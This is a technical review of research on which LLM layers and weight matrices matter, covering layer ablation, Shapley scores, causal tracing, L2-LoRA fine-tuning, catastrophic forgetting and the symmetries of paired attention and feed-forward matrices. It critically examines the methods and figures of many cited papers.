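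Real middle layers seem to resemble the first case. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, found that removing any single middle or late layer from LLaMA-3.1-8B hardly changed its accuracy on HellaSwag. When Men and colleagues removed nine late layers from Llama2-7B at once, its HellaSwag score fell from 71.3% to 53.0%. That is only about two points per layer, so small separate effects could explain much of the drop, and the models differ. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) provides more direct evidence by measuring how skipping one layer changes what all later layers compute. Nearly every layer mattered for predicting the current token, but layers in the second half depended very little on one another. These later layers mostly add separate contributions to the same total, as the two layers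 in the table do.

A model can work well without a layer even when its layers are not interchangeable. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) overwrote one layer with another's weights and measured how much the model's predictions changed, using Kullback–Leibler divergence. In GPT-2-Medium, an old model with 24 layers, doing this among layers 4 to 8 gave divergences of about 0.04, while doing it with layers 0 and 1 gave 2.60. In Qwen3-8B, the average for neighbouring layers was 1.13, so few of them could replace each other. Yet deleting layer 17 from that model raised perplexity by only 2.5%.

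Garcia also found that the method of choosing which layer to delete matters. Choosing the layer whose internal representations most resembled its neighbour's meant deleting layer 7 instead, which raised perplexity by 9.6%. In Qwen3-8B, swapping the positions of two layers, so that both still ran, was a much better guide to which layer to delete than overwriting one with the other. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two tests led to equally harmful deletions.

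### Shapley values in larger and mixture-of-experts models

Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with backups by measuring what a part contributes in every possible company. For a model with a set $N$ of $n$ parts, let $v(S)$ be its performance when only the parts in $S$ are present. Part $i$ then scores

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

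In the two-layer example, fair division gives each layer a score of 0.346, half of the total damage, whether the layers are backups or a chain. This score alone therefore can't distinguish the two cases. Comparing it with the single-removal score can, because the single-removal score is far lower for backups (0.018) and higher for a chain (0.693).

The number of subsets doubles with each added part, so an exact calculation is impractical. In *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024) counted the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer separately and removed only up to four adjacent parts at a time. For Llama3-8B, which has 64 such parts, their formula gives 248 combinations. They averaged results over six question-answering tasks and also removed each part by itself.

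| Model | Shapley share of the top three parts | Accuracy lost by removing one of the most important parts | Accuracy lost by removing one of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 29.1% | 29.3 points | 1.6 points |
| Llama3-70B | 37.0% | 36.7 points | 0.9 points |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 37.5% | 23.5 points | 1.3 points |

If every part had an equal share, three parts would have 4.7% of the total in Llama3-8B and 1.9% in Llama3-70B. In every model, the top three were both parts of the first layer and the feed-forward part of another early layer. Removing one of them often reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, so the losses in the third column could not have been much larger even if the damage had been worse.

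The low scores elsewhere are less reliable. Four adjacent parts amount to only two layers, so the method cannot detect a backup further away. Gromov and colleagues could delete dozens of Llama-2-70B's 80 layers before accuracy collapsed, which suggests that backups extend well beyond the next layer. This casts doubt on Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi's assumption that distant layers interact only weakly. In the middle of the model, these Shapley values probably have most of the same weakness as single removals.

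It is unclear whether importance becomes more concentrated as models grow. Importance was more uneven in Llama3-70B than in Llama3-8B, but ADEPT's probe showed a slightly flatter pattern in Qwen3-8B than in Qwen3-1.7B. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that Qwen-2.5 models of up to 32 billion parameters all make limited use of their later layers, though it describes some of its measures as unstable.

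Each layer of Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, has eight alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, and sends each token through only some of them. Removing a feed-forward part means removing all eight. Mixtral still scored better than guessing on five of the six tasks after losing one of its most important parts. Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi suggest that routing tokens to different experts keeps a model from relying too much on any one layer, but they did not test this. Many later mixture-of-experts models have far more experts per layer, so they may behave differently.

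### Why the end layers can matter without storing facts

The first layers begin to add context to each token's vector, for example by joining the pieces of a name that the tokeniser has split, and every later layer was trained on input that already includes these additions. Removing the first layers should therefore hurt performance on every task, while losing stored facts should mainly reduce accuracy on questions about those facts.

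The evidence fits the first description better. The parts that Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi identified dominated all six tasks, including BoolQ, in which a passage supplies the answer. Song, Wang and colleagues gave LLaMA-3.1-8B the still simpler task of looking up a value in a list of key–value pairs. Removing one of the first few layers cut accuracy by as much as 80 points. The model needs no general knowledge to find an entry in its prompt, so forgotten facts cannot explain this drop. The early layers may still store facts, but their importance would be high either way.

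Only the matrix that scores the vocabulary comes after the last layer, so no other layer can compensate for its removal. Men and colleagues tested the last layer's parts separately in Llama2-7B, measuring perplexity on books.

| Removed from the last layer | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.60 |
| Attention part | 7.65 |
| Feed-forward part | 12.35 |
| Whole layer | 13.37 |

Almost all the damage comes from the feed-forward part, which the team regards as effectively part of the final word classifier. On this view, it turns a nearly finished answer into suitable scores for tens of thousands of tokens. That would also help explain why ADEPT's probe rated the last layer so low in the smaller Qwen models. Predicting the next word of a book requires sensible probabilities over the whole vocabulary, while a multiple-choice question mainly requires one letter to score higher than three others.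 The models also differ, so testing this explanation would require running both probes on the same model.

### Rankings by task and form of answer

To test the effect of answer format directly, Song, Wang and colleagues removed single layers from LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and asked the same MMLU questions in three ways. Only the earliest layers mattered much when they compared the probabilities of the answer options or of their continuations, but removing middle and deep layers also caused substantial drops when the model had to write out its answer. The questions required the same facts each time, so the extra importance of the deeper layers must come from the demands of producing a written answer.

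Removing a layer can hurt long answers much more than short ones, because errors accumulate as the model generates text. Suppose the removal raises the chance of an error that ruins the answer from 0.1% to 1% per token. A one-token answer is hardly affected, but the chance of completing a 200-token solution without such an error falls from 82% to 13%. Men and colleagues suggest that accumulated errors may explain why their shortened models did so badly at summaries. A large drop on a test that requires long answers is therefore weak evidence that the missing layer had a special role in reasoning.

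The ranking also changes with the task. These results all come from Song, Wang and colleagues, who removed one layer at a time.

| Task | Model | Most sensitive layers | Largest drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up key–value pairs | LLaMA-3.1-8B | First few | 80 points |
| HellaSwag | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Early | 30 points |
| MathQA, multiple choice | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Early, with smaller drops into the middle | 6 points |
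| GSM8K, written solutions | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Early and middle | About 60 points |
| GSM8K, written solutions | Qwen3-8B | Several, including 6, 23 and 35 | More than 50 points |

They conclude that knowledge and retrieval depend on shallow layers and reasoning on deeper ones. The table supports this only in part. The reasoning tests with the largest drops are also the ones that require long written answers, and LLaMA's most sensitive layers on GSM8K are not especially deep. Gromov and colleagues also count HellaSwag as a reasoning task, while Song, Wang and colleagues use it to measure knowledge. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), a study of 16 models and 24 benchmarks, avoids having to classify tasks this way by placing them on a continuum, on the grounds that most require both knowledge and reasoning.

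The importance of Qwen3-8B's last layer, layer 35, on GSM8K came from a few attention heads. Removing some of them individually lowered the score by about 60 points, while removing most of the layer's other heads had almost no effect. In Llama2-7B, by contrast, removing the last layer's attention barely changed perplexity. Because the two results come from different models and different tests, we can't tell which accounts for the difference.

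*Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) similarly places knowledge in the shallow layers and reasoning in the deep ones, but without removing any layers. It compares each layer's output when a model answers immediately with its output when the model reasons first. The outputs are similar in the lower layers and diverge higher up. But differences between the two ways of answering have had little chance to build up in the first layers, so this pattern would appear no matter where the facts were stored.

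*Attend First, Consolidate Later* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2024) gives better evidence that some tasks finish early. While a model answered "What is the capital of Italy?", the researchers replaced the internal vectors for "Italy" with those for "France" from another prompt. If they did this in the first two thirds of the layers, the model answered "Paris". If they did it later, the model still answered "Rome", because the information it needed had already reached the token producing the answer. Replacing the vectors of all earlier tokens with noise was also harmless in roughly the top 30% of the layers. For sums of single-digit numbers, noise was harmless only in the top 10%, and skipping attention in the upper layers reduced the model to guessing, regardless of where the skipping began. Whether a model needs late attention therefore depends on the question. *Garbage Attention in Large Language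 Models* (2026) offers a possible reason why so much late attention can be removed. Heads that attend mainly to the marker at the start of the text are most common in deeper layers, and removing them has little effect.

### Head scores in TinyLlama

One map that peaks in the middle comes from Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*. He scored all 704 attention heads of TinyLlama, a model with 22 layers, on 500 mathematics problems from GSM8K. The highest scores were in layers 8 to 16. Although he calls them Shapley values, they do not measure accuracy or loss. For each head, he recorded which position received the most attention and computed

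$$\phi_i = H_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j \neq i} I(i;j)$$

where $H_i$ is the entropy of those positions, a measure of how much they vary, and $I(i;j)$ is the information that heads $i$ and $j$ in the same layer share. A head that always looks at the same place gets a low entropy, even if the model depends on what it copies.

The second term also has the wrong sign for a Shapley value. Two identical heads with entropy $H$ have a joint entropy of only $H$, so each should score $H/2$. The published formula gives each of them $1.5H$, so a head scores higher when it duplicates others. The middle layers of TinyLlama may therefore score high because their heads are redundant.

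Bouchaffra tested the scores by removing heads from GPT-2. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of heads in each layer raised perplexity on GSM8K from 28.4 to 33.4, while removing heads at random raised it to about 38.0. When he removed fewer than about 12%, random choices sometimes did better. He removed no heads from TinyLlama, so the peak in its scores at layers 8 to 16 shows where attention patterns vary and overlap. It does not conflict with the removal experiments that single out the first layers.

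## Comparing layers before and after domain fine-tuning

Researchers compare the original model with its fine-tuned copy by measuring how far each layer's weights moved, tracing which layers carry the answer in each model, or repeating the run with only some layers trainable. The paper on the L2-LoRA method uses all three approaches to argue that general knowledge sits in the lower layers and that fine-tuning builds task knowledge in the higher ones. Other work from 2025 and 2026 agrees with some parts of this argument and contradicts other parts.

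### How far the weights moved

A weight-change map usually combines the changes in a layer's matrices into one number:

$$\Delta^{(l)} = \sqrt{\sum_{W \in \text{layer } l} \lVert W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}} \rVert_F^2}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the L2 norm over all the entries of a matrix. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, applied this formula to the four attention projections of OLMo2 models. In the 13B model, the change was about 0.05 in the early layers, rose steadily after the midpoint and passed 0.10 in the last layer. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape LLM Alignment Quality* (2025) also found that change grows toward the upper layers. The map in *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan* (2025) includes two matrices outside the layers, the input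 embeddings and the output matrix that scores the vocabulary. These two changed most, followed by the feed-forward gate matrices of layers 21 to 23.

*LISA* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that during LoRA training of GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B, the embedding or output matrix often had a norm hundreds of times that of the middle layers, while full fine-tuning showed no such gap. The paper treats these norms as a sign of which layers matter, and proposes a training method that always updates both matrices plus a few randomly chosen layers. But its formula averages the norm of the weights themselves, without subtracting the starting values, so it doesn't measure change. If the LoRA norms were computed from small adapters in the middle layers but from the complete embedding and output matrices, a gap of that size would appear regardless of what the model learned.

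Even an accurate measure of weight change has to be compared with the size of the original weights. *Memorization* (2025) warns that a small update can matter a great deal to a tiny weight, and a large one hardly at all to a huge weight. Dividing by the norm of the original matrix helps only partly, because the change in a layer's output, $\Delta W x$, also depends on the input $x$. For an input of (1, 0), a weight change of (0, 5) leaves the output the same, while a change of (0.1, 0) shifts it by 0.1.

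Storage format can also alter the map. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) compares two 120B models, one stored in 16-bit format and the other in 4-bit. In the 16-bit model, the experts that every token passes through accounted for 43% of the squared change. In the 4-bit model, those experts didn't change at all, probably because rounding erased such small updates. Both models' weights changed by roughly 0.003% overall, yet their benchmark gains differed.

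### Large movements with small effects

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the top layers move most because the training signal is strongest at the output and weakens toward the lower layers. That would follow under plain gradient descent. But Han, Song and Park (2026) point out in *A Deafening Silence* that under Adam, a weight whose gradient keeps the same sign moves by nearly the full learning rate at every step, however small the gradient is.

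Over 1,000 steps of training with Adam, a weight with a constant gradient of 0.000001 typically moves about thirty times as far as one whose gradient is randomly 1 or −1, because the second weight's steps mostly cancel. A map of weight changes after training with Adam therefore largely shows how consistently the data pushed each weight in one direction, and is a poor measure of how much the loss depended on that push.

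Parameters can move far during fine-tuning with little effect on the model's predictions. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) gives direct evidence of this from Qwen2.5 models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, with updates restricted to a small set of adapter parameters. Randomly chosen sets moved about as far as carefully selected ones but left the model's predictions almost unchanged. The selected parameters were mostly in the lower layers, yet the predictions differed most in the later layers, as measured with the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to a middle layer's vector to get token predictions from it. A map of where behaviour changes can therefore peak in layers far above the weights that caused the change.

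*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* also correlated how much each layer changed with the tuned models' gains in accuracy. The correlation was strongest around 60% of the way up the model, although the top layers changed more. A correlation across many tuned models doesn't prove that the middle layers produced the gains.

Weight change during fine-tuning is a good enough guide for choosing which layers should learn a new task. *Grow, Don't Overwrite* (2026) ranks layers by how much their weights change in a preliminary tuning run, then adds new capacity only to the top-ranked layers. Growing 9 or 10 layers worked as well as growing all of them, with roughly half the trainable parameters, though ten randomly chosen layers might do nearly as well.

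### Causal tracing step by step

Causal tracing examines the vectors that pass through a model instead of its weights. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced it for facts such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", with the answer "Seattle". It takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the researcher records the vector at every position and layer.
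2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "Space Needle", so the model can no longer tell which object the sentence is about.
3. In the restoration run, the noise stays, but the researcher replaces one vector, at one position and layer, with its clean version. All later computation continues from there.

If $P$, $P_*$ and $P_{*,\,\text{restored}}$ are the probabilities of the right answer in these runs, then

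$$\text{total effect} = P - P_*, \qquad \text{indirect effect} = P_{*,\,\text{restored}} - P_*$$

For this prompt, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports probabilities of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, so the total effect is 0.922. If restoring the vector at the last token of "Space Needle" raised the probability to 0.301 in layer 15 but only to 0.021 in layer 40 (both values are invented), the indirect effects would be 0.300 and 0.020, or about 33% and 2% of the total effect. Repeating the third run for every position and layer, and averaging the indirect effects over many facts, produces a heatmap.

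Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at the subject's last token, in layer 15, brought back 8.7 points. When they restored the feed-forward and attention outputs separately, the peak effects at that token were 6.6 points for feed-forward and 1.6 for attention. A second group of strong effects appeared in the last layers at the final token of the prompt, where attention mattered more. The team had expected this second group because the model has to produce its answer there.

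They interpret this to mean that feed-forward parts in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. A further experiment supports this. They again restored a clean vector, but held the later feed-forward outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring the vector in the lowest layers then no longer had an effect, while restoring it in higher layers kept most of its effect. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead made no such difference.

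A clean vector in a low layer helps because it carries the information that the subject is the Space Needle, which feed-forward parts in higher layers can then use to supply the city. A high tracing score in a low layer is therefore no evidence that the fact is stored there.

The results also depend on the model and on which words are traced. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) repeated the procedure on GPT-J and found a strong attention effect in the earliest layers, which it attributes to joining the pieces of the subject's name. *Relation Also Knows* (2024) traced the words that express the relation instead of the subject, and found the most active feed-forward parts in either early or middle-late layers. Resolution is also limited because researchers commonly restore several neighbouring layers together, ten in one published heatmap of the Space Needle prompt, so a peak at layer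 15 may represent a broad band. A peak doesn't by itself show where an edit to the weights will work.

### L2-LoRA's tracing of whole answers

Ordinary tracing needs a subject to corrupt and a short answer to check, and a worked solution to a mathematics problem has neither. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *L2-LoRA*, therefore add noise to randomly selected tokens of the input and sum the recovery over all $T$ tokens of the reference answer:

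$$\mathrm{IE}^{(l)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[p\big(y_t \mid x_{\text{noise}}, v_{(t,l)}\big) - p\big(y_t \mid x_{\text{noise}}\big)\Big]$$

Here $y_t$ is a token of the answer and $v_{(t,l)}$ is the restored vector. Averaging the result over a dataset and normalising it across layers gives each layer a score relative to the others.

Zhang, Xie and Zhang compared Llama2-7B with two models derived from it: MetaMath-7B, tuned on mathematics, and CodeLlama-7B, trained further on code. The scores were concentrated in the lower layers of the base model and shifted toward the higher layers in the tuned models. The same happened for commonsense reasoning. They conclude that pretrained world knowledge lies mainly in the lower layers and that fine-tuning moves task knowledge upward.

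The shift may be real even if nothing moved from the lower layers to the upper ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that restoring vectors in the lower half of the base model has a total effect of 0.02, and in the upper half 0.01. After tuning, the lower half still has 0.02, but the upper half has 0.08. The lower half's share falls from 67% to 20% only because tuning increased the upper half's effect. The scores are also spread fairly evenly across layers. A perfectly even spread over 32 layers would give each layer 3.1%, and the axes of the published curves reach only 8% for mathematics and 6% for code.

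The formula also has a gap, because it uses the same index $t$ for the answer token and for the position of the restored vector. The layers where restoring a vector helps most depend on its position. Restoring a corrupted word of the question helps most in the low layers, before the damage has spread to other positions, while restoring the vector from which the model is about to predict an answer token helps most at the top, where that vector nearly is the prediction. A layer score that mixes the two kinds of position could rise or fall with the balance between question and answer.

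CodeLlama raises a different doubt. Zhang, Xie and Zhang include it in their comparisons for commonsense and mathematics, and describe the upward shift there as consistent. If a model trained mainly on code shows the shift on commonsense questions, further training in general may cause it, even if no commonsense knowledge has moved.

The main evidence against relocation comes from Du, Li and colleagues (2025), *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. They asked base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B whether simple statements were true. In their version of tracing, they took vectors from a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and inserted them into a false one that differed only in the subject. In the Llama models, the maps from before and after training correlated at 0.979 to 0.998 on all seven datasets, one of which contained facts from the training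 data. Vectors from the base model almost always still worked in the post-trained model, but vectors from the post-trained model often failed in the base model. This suggests that training kept the old representations and added new ones.

These correlations probably overstate the agreement. Du and colleagues set values in the lower half of each map's range to zero before comparing, so cells that are zero in both maps can raise the correlation. They also studied general instruction training, with one-word answers, whereas MetaMath was trained to write out solutions. Both findings can hold if facts stay where they were while writing a worked solution comes to depend on higher layers.

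### Weight change against the traced location

Zhang, Xie and Zhang also checked whether ordinary LoRA changes the layers that tracing had picked out. They tuned Llama2-7B on MetaMathQA, a large set of mathematics questions, and measured how much each layer's query and value matrices changed. The changes had minimal correlation with the traced location, and the lower layers changed considerably. The team regards this as a failure of LoRA and blames the changes in the lower layers for the loss of general ability. But the size of a weight change is a poor sign of its effect, so the mismatch alone doesn't show that LoRA adapted the wrong layers.

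Under L2-LoRA, the lower layers changed little and the upper layers changed more, which the team describes as alignment with the knowledge. This pattern is almost inevitable because the penalty is strongest in the lower layers.

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch in a broader study, *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*. They fully fine-tuned four models of up to 7B parameters on six datasets for sentiment, translation and question answering. They then used edge attribution patching to find the connections each task relied on. This method is a fast approximation to tracing that multiplies a gradient by the difference between clean and corrupted activations. Important connections clustered in a few layers, which were generally not the ones whose attention patterns had changed most. The vectors themselves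 changed most in roughly the last tenth of the model.

The same study suggests that shared components are a better predictor of forgetting, since training on one task hurt another more when both relied on the same components. When Li and colleagues froze the shared components and trained the rest, the harmed task recovered part of its lost performance. This is a reason to identify what the old ability depends on before tuning, rather than look afterwards for the weights that changed.

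### Training only some of the layers

The most direct comparison is to train some layers, freeze the rest and measure both learning and forgetting. Zhang, Xie and Zhang first trained Llama2-7B on MetaMathQA one layer at a time. Training a low layer improved mathematics less and hurt performance on general questions more than training a high layer did. However, the plotted changes are small, on an axis that ends at two percentage points. The researchers then trained progressively larger groups of layers, starting from either end of the model, and tested general knowledge with MMLU and arithmetic with AddSub, a set of short word problems.

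| Layers trained | MMLU | AddSub |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.95 | 3.29 |
| Lowest 2 | 40.37 | 3.29 |
| Lowest 4 | 41.45 | 4.05 |
| Lowest 6 | 41.71 | 11.14 |
| Highest 2 | 43.85 | 13.42 |
| Highest 4 | 43.68 | 14.68 |
| Highest 6 | 43.88 | 17.22 |

MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the 3.6-point drop after training the two lowest layers is too large to result from the choice of questions. Those layers were clearly the wrong ones to train for this task. Training the highest layers gave better arithmetic with almost no loss on MMLU.

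The rest of the table fits the storage explanation less well. If the lowest layers hold general knowledge and training overwrites it, training six of them should do at least as much damage as training two. Instead, MMLU rises again to 41.71 with six. One possible reason is that the two lowest layers have to change drastically to lower the loss when only they are trained, whereas training six spreads the change across more layers.

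The AddSub scores are also a doubtful measure of the knowledge in the upper layers. A model that scores 44% on MMLU but 3% on simple sums is probably not writing its answers in the expected form. The top layers can correct the form of an answer directly, so some of the gain there may have little to do with arithmetic.

Position alone explains why changes to the bottom layers do more harm. In a simplified model by Zheng and colleagues, each layer multiplies its input by $I + W^l$, where $I$ passes the input on unchanged and the norm of $W^l$ is at most $\delta$. A disturbance can then grow by a factor of up to $1 + \delta$ in every later layer. With $\delta = 0.05$, a change in layer 2 of a 32-layer model could grow by a factor of $1.05^{30}$, or about 4.3, before it reaches the output, while a change in layer 32 can't grow. This is an upper bound for a linear network, but the shifts the team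 measured during actual fine-tuning also seemed to start in the bottom layers and spread upward. A disturbance could grow in the same way even if the lowest layers only prepared tokens for the layers that hold the facts.

Other experiments give conflicting results on which end of the model to train. Zhu and colleagues repeated their five-skill training, updating only the first 23 or only the last 5 of the model's 28 language layers. Training the last 5 produced little learning and little forgetting. Training the first 23 produced about as much learning as training the whole model, with much less forgetting. Training the lower layers is evidently not harmful in itself, at least when the middle layers are trained too and the top ones stay frozen. Zhu and colleagues credit the frozen top layers with keeping the model's output distribution from drifting.

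Zhao and colleagues found that the middle layers were best for learning. They divided OLMo2 models into five equal segments and placed LoRA adapters in some of them, keeping the number of trained parameters nearly constant. On GSM8K, the 7B model reached 37.5% with adapters only in the second segment from the bottom, compared with 28% when every layer had them. The 13B model scored 30% with adapters in the middle three segments, 27% with all five and 22% with only the lowest. The 1B model scored 13.5% with adapters only in the top segment, compared with 19% for all layers. These results conflict with L2-LoRA's arithmetic results, in which the top layers learned fastest, but Zhang, Xie and Zhang tested groups of layers only at the bottom and top of the model.

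The evidence that training only the middle layers also causes less forgetting is weak. On two sets of instruction prompts, OLMo2-13B had perplexities of 14.54 and 13.60 after training the middle layers, and 14.70 and 13.76 after training all layers. The differences are about 1%, and the test doesn't measure factual knowledge.

### L2-LoRA's results on keeping knowledge

L2-LoRA adds a penalty on the size of each layer's adapter update:

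$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \eta \sum_{l} n_l\, \lVert \Delta W_l \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\eta$ sets the overall strength, and $n_l$ is meant to be the layer's tracing score for general knowledge. To avoid running the tracing, the team replaced the scores with a fixed schedule. The weight $n_l$ is 1 in the lowest third of the layers, falls along a cubic curve through the middle third and stays at a small constant $\tau$ in the top third. The experiments therefore test the rule "protect the lower layers", and the method would have been the same if the team had chosen that rule for another reason.

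In the main retention test, the team tuned the original Llama-7B on 170,000 commonsense questions. ARC-Challenge, a science exam, measured the new task.

| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B before tuning | 29.8% | 41.7% |
| LoRA | 23.1% | 61.3% |
| L2-LoRA | 28.3% | 65.6% |

The original model scored less than five points above the 25% expected from guessing. Corrected for guessing, the model knew about 6.4% of the answers before tuning and 4.4% after L2-LoRA. After LoRA, it scored 23.1%, which is below chance and suggests that it had also become worse at choosing an answer letter. L2-LoRA preserved some knowledge, but the original model had shown very little on this test.

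The results for three tasks in a row are weaker still. After the first task, LoRA scored 25.7% and L2-LoRA 28.3%. They scored 23.1% and 23.8% after the second, and 23.3% and 23.6% after the third. All four later scores are below chance. LoRA's 25.7% also differs from its 23.1% in the main test, which used the same commonsense training, though the team took the 23.1% from another paper. The rows for L2-LoRA after the second task and LoRA after the third have identical scores in all four subject groups but different averages, so at least one entry must be wrong.

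L2-LoRA looks better at learning new tasks. With Llama2-7B, it scored 65.3% on GSM8K, compared with 60.6% for LoRA and 66.5% for full fine-tuning. It also beat LoRA on seven of eight commonsense tests, but the commonsense figures for LoRA also come from earlier papers, so differences in training could explain part of the gap.

Llama-7B dates from 2023, and a current model would start far enough above chance to test retention properly. Like the penalty of Song and colleagues, this one still needs to be compared with a uniform penalty of the same total strength, and ideally also with one that protects the upper layers most.

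### Forgetting outside the layers

All of these layer comparisons could miss a large part of the damage. Han, Song and Park trained six models of up to 1.4B parameters on Korean text, freezing one group of parameters at a time, and measured forgetting as the rise in loss on English and code. In five of the models, freezing the entries with the smallest typical gradients in the output matrix, which is outside the layers, prevented 31% to 51% of the forgetting without slowing the learning of Korean. Freezing an equal number of parameters inside the layers prevented only 0.4% to 12.3%. The sixth model collapsed at its usual learning rate.

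The cause is the behaviour of Adam described above. At each step, training raises the score of the token that comes next and slightly lowers the scores of all the others. A token that rarely appears in the Korean text therefore gets a tiny push in the same direction at almost every step, and Adam turns these pushes into full-sized updates. Input embeddings of absent tokens get no such push, and freezing them made almost no difference. So although both matrices changed most in the Tibetan map, only the output matrix may have mattered for forgetting.

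With English instruction data, which shares much of its vocabulary with the old text, the output matrix mattered far less, and freezing the feed-forward matrices prevented 28% to 45% of the forgetting. An English medical corpus probably falls between the two cases. Han and colleagues estimate the risk beforehand by counting how many tokens of the old text are rare in the new corpus. LoRA normally leaves the output matrix frozen. When the team trained it alongside the adapters, forgetting rose 16-fold in one model and 23-fold in another.

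## Comparing the attention and feed-forward matrices

A layer in most current models has seven large matrices, four in attention and three in the feed-forward part. Readers can compare them within a layer using a map that has a column for each matrix. However, some of these matrices act only in pairs, and for certain scores, part of the comparison follows from algebra and is the same for any probe.

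### Paired matrices

The value and output matrices affect the model's output only through their product $W_O W_V$, so multiplying the value matrix by a constant $c$ and dividing the output matrix by $c$ leaves the model's text unchanged. But this rescaling divides the gradients of the value weights by $c$ and multiplies those of the output weights by $c$. Fisher scores average the squared gradients, so with $c = 2$ the value matrix's scores fall to a quarter and the output matrix's scores quadruple.

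A toy model with one value weight and one output weight shows this. Its prediction is the product of the two weights, the target is 5, and the loss is half the squared error.

| Quantity | Value weight | Output weight | Value weight, doubled | Output weight, halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Slope | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Squared slope | 9 | 4 | 2.25 | 16 |
| Weight times slope | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

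The value weight has the higher Fisher score (squared slope) before the rescaling and the lower one after it, though the model predicts 6 both times. If fine-tuning moves every weight by about the same amount, the scores are right that the halved output weight has become the riskier one to change. But rescaling doesn't change the model's knowledge, so we can't use the ratio between the two scores to determine which matrix holds it.

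The last row of the table is no coincidence. Since the loss doesn't depend on $c$, its derivative with respect to $c$ is zero:

$$0 = \frac{d}{dc}\,\mathcal{L}\!\left(cW_V,\; \tfrac{1}{c}W_O\right)\Big|_{c=1} = \sum_{i \in W_V} w_i g_i \;-\; \sum_{j \in W_O} w_j g_j$$

The summed weight-times-gradient scores of the value and output matrices are therefore equal for any probe and at any point in training. Their mean scores are equal only if the matrices are the same size. In LLaMA3-8B, four query heads share each value head, so the value matrix has a quarter as many weights as the output matrix and its mean score is four times the output matrix's, regardless of what either matrix does.

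The same argument covers other pairs of matrices. Attention scores depend on the product of a query and a key, so the sums for the query and key matrices are equal. In the feed-forward part, doubling the up matrix and halving the down matrix leaves the output unchanged, so their sums are also equal, and so are their means, because the two matrices have the same number of weights. The gate matrix has no matching partner because its output passes through a nonlinear function.

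Qwen3 goes further and normalises every query and key before comparing them. Multiplying its query matrix by $c$ then has no effect at all, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\sum_{i \in W_Q} w_i g_i = 0$$

and the same holds for the key matrix. A signed map of Qwen3 would show two blank columns even though the model can't find anything in its context without queries and keys.

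Some models add constants called biases after multiplying by a matrix, and these equalities fail if the map leaves them out. With a value bias $b_V$, the rescaling must multiply the bias by $c$ too, and the sum for the output matrix equals the sum for the value matrix plus the sum for its bias. When normalisation follows the query matrix, the sums for that matrix and its bias add up to zero. The parameter counts that Zhu and colleagues give for Qwen2-7B are consistent with 4,608 biases per layer, the number needed for the queries, keys and values. LLaMA3 and Qwen3 have no biases on these three.

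Taking the absolute value of each product before adding removes the ties, but the sum can then change even when the model's text doesn't. Mixing the dimensions inside a value head and undoing the mixing in the output matrix leaves both the text and the signed sum unchanged, but generally changes the sum of absolute values.

### ADEPT's matrix scores

Zhang and colleagues report that the up and down matrices score highest in the most important layers of the Qwen3 models. In LLaMA3-8B, the up, down and gate matrices all score high, but their lead over the attention matrices is smaller and the scores are more spread out. They take these results as a sign that the feed-forward matrices do much of the model's information processing.

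If the heatmaps show the paper's average of signed products, the up and down columns must be identical, so their shared top score counts as only one observation. That definition would also make the query and key columns zero for the Qwen3 models, leaving only the value, output and gate matrices for a meaningful comparison with up and down.

There is a good reason to doubt that the heatmaps show that average. ADEPT also scores the normalisation weights in each layer, which multiply the vector just before attention and just before the feed-forward part. Doubling the second set and halving the gate and up matrices leaves the model unchanged, so the sum for those normalisation weights equals the sums for gate and up combined. But there are only a few thousand normalisation weights, against tens of millions in each matrix of an 8B model. If $m$ is the width of the feed-forward part, then

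$$\text{mean}_{\text{norm}} = m\,(\text{mean}_{\text{gate}} + \text{mean}_{\text{up}})$$

With $m$ in the thousands, the normalisation weights should score far higher than every matrix unless the gate and up scores almost exactly cancel. This is hard to reconcile with the report that the up and down matrices dominate.

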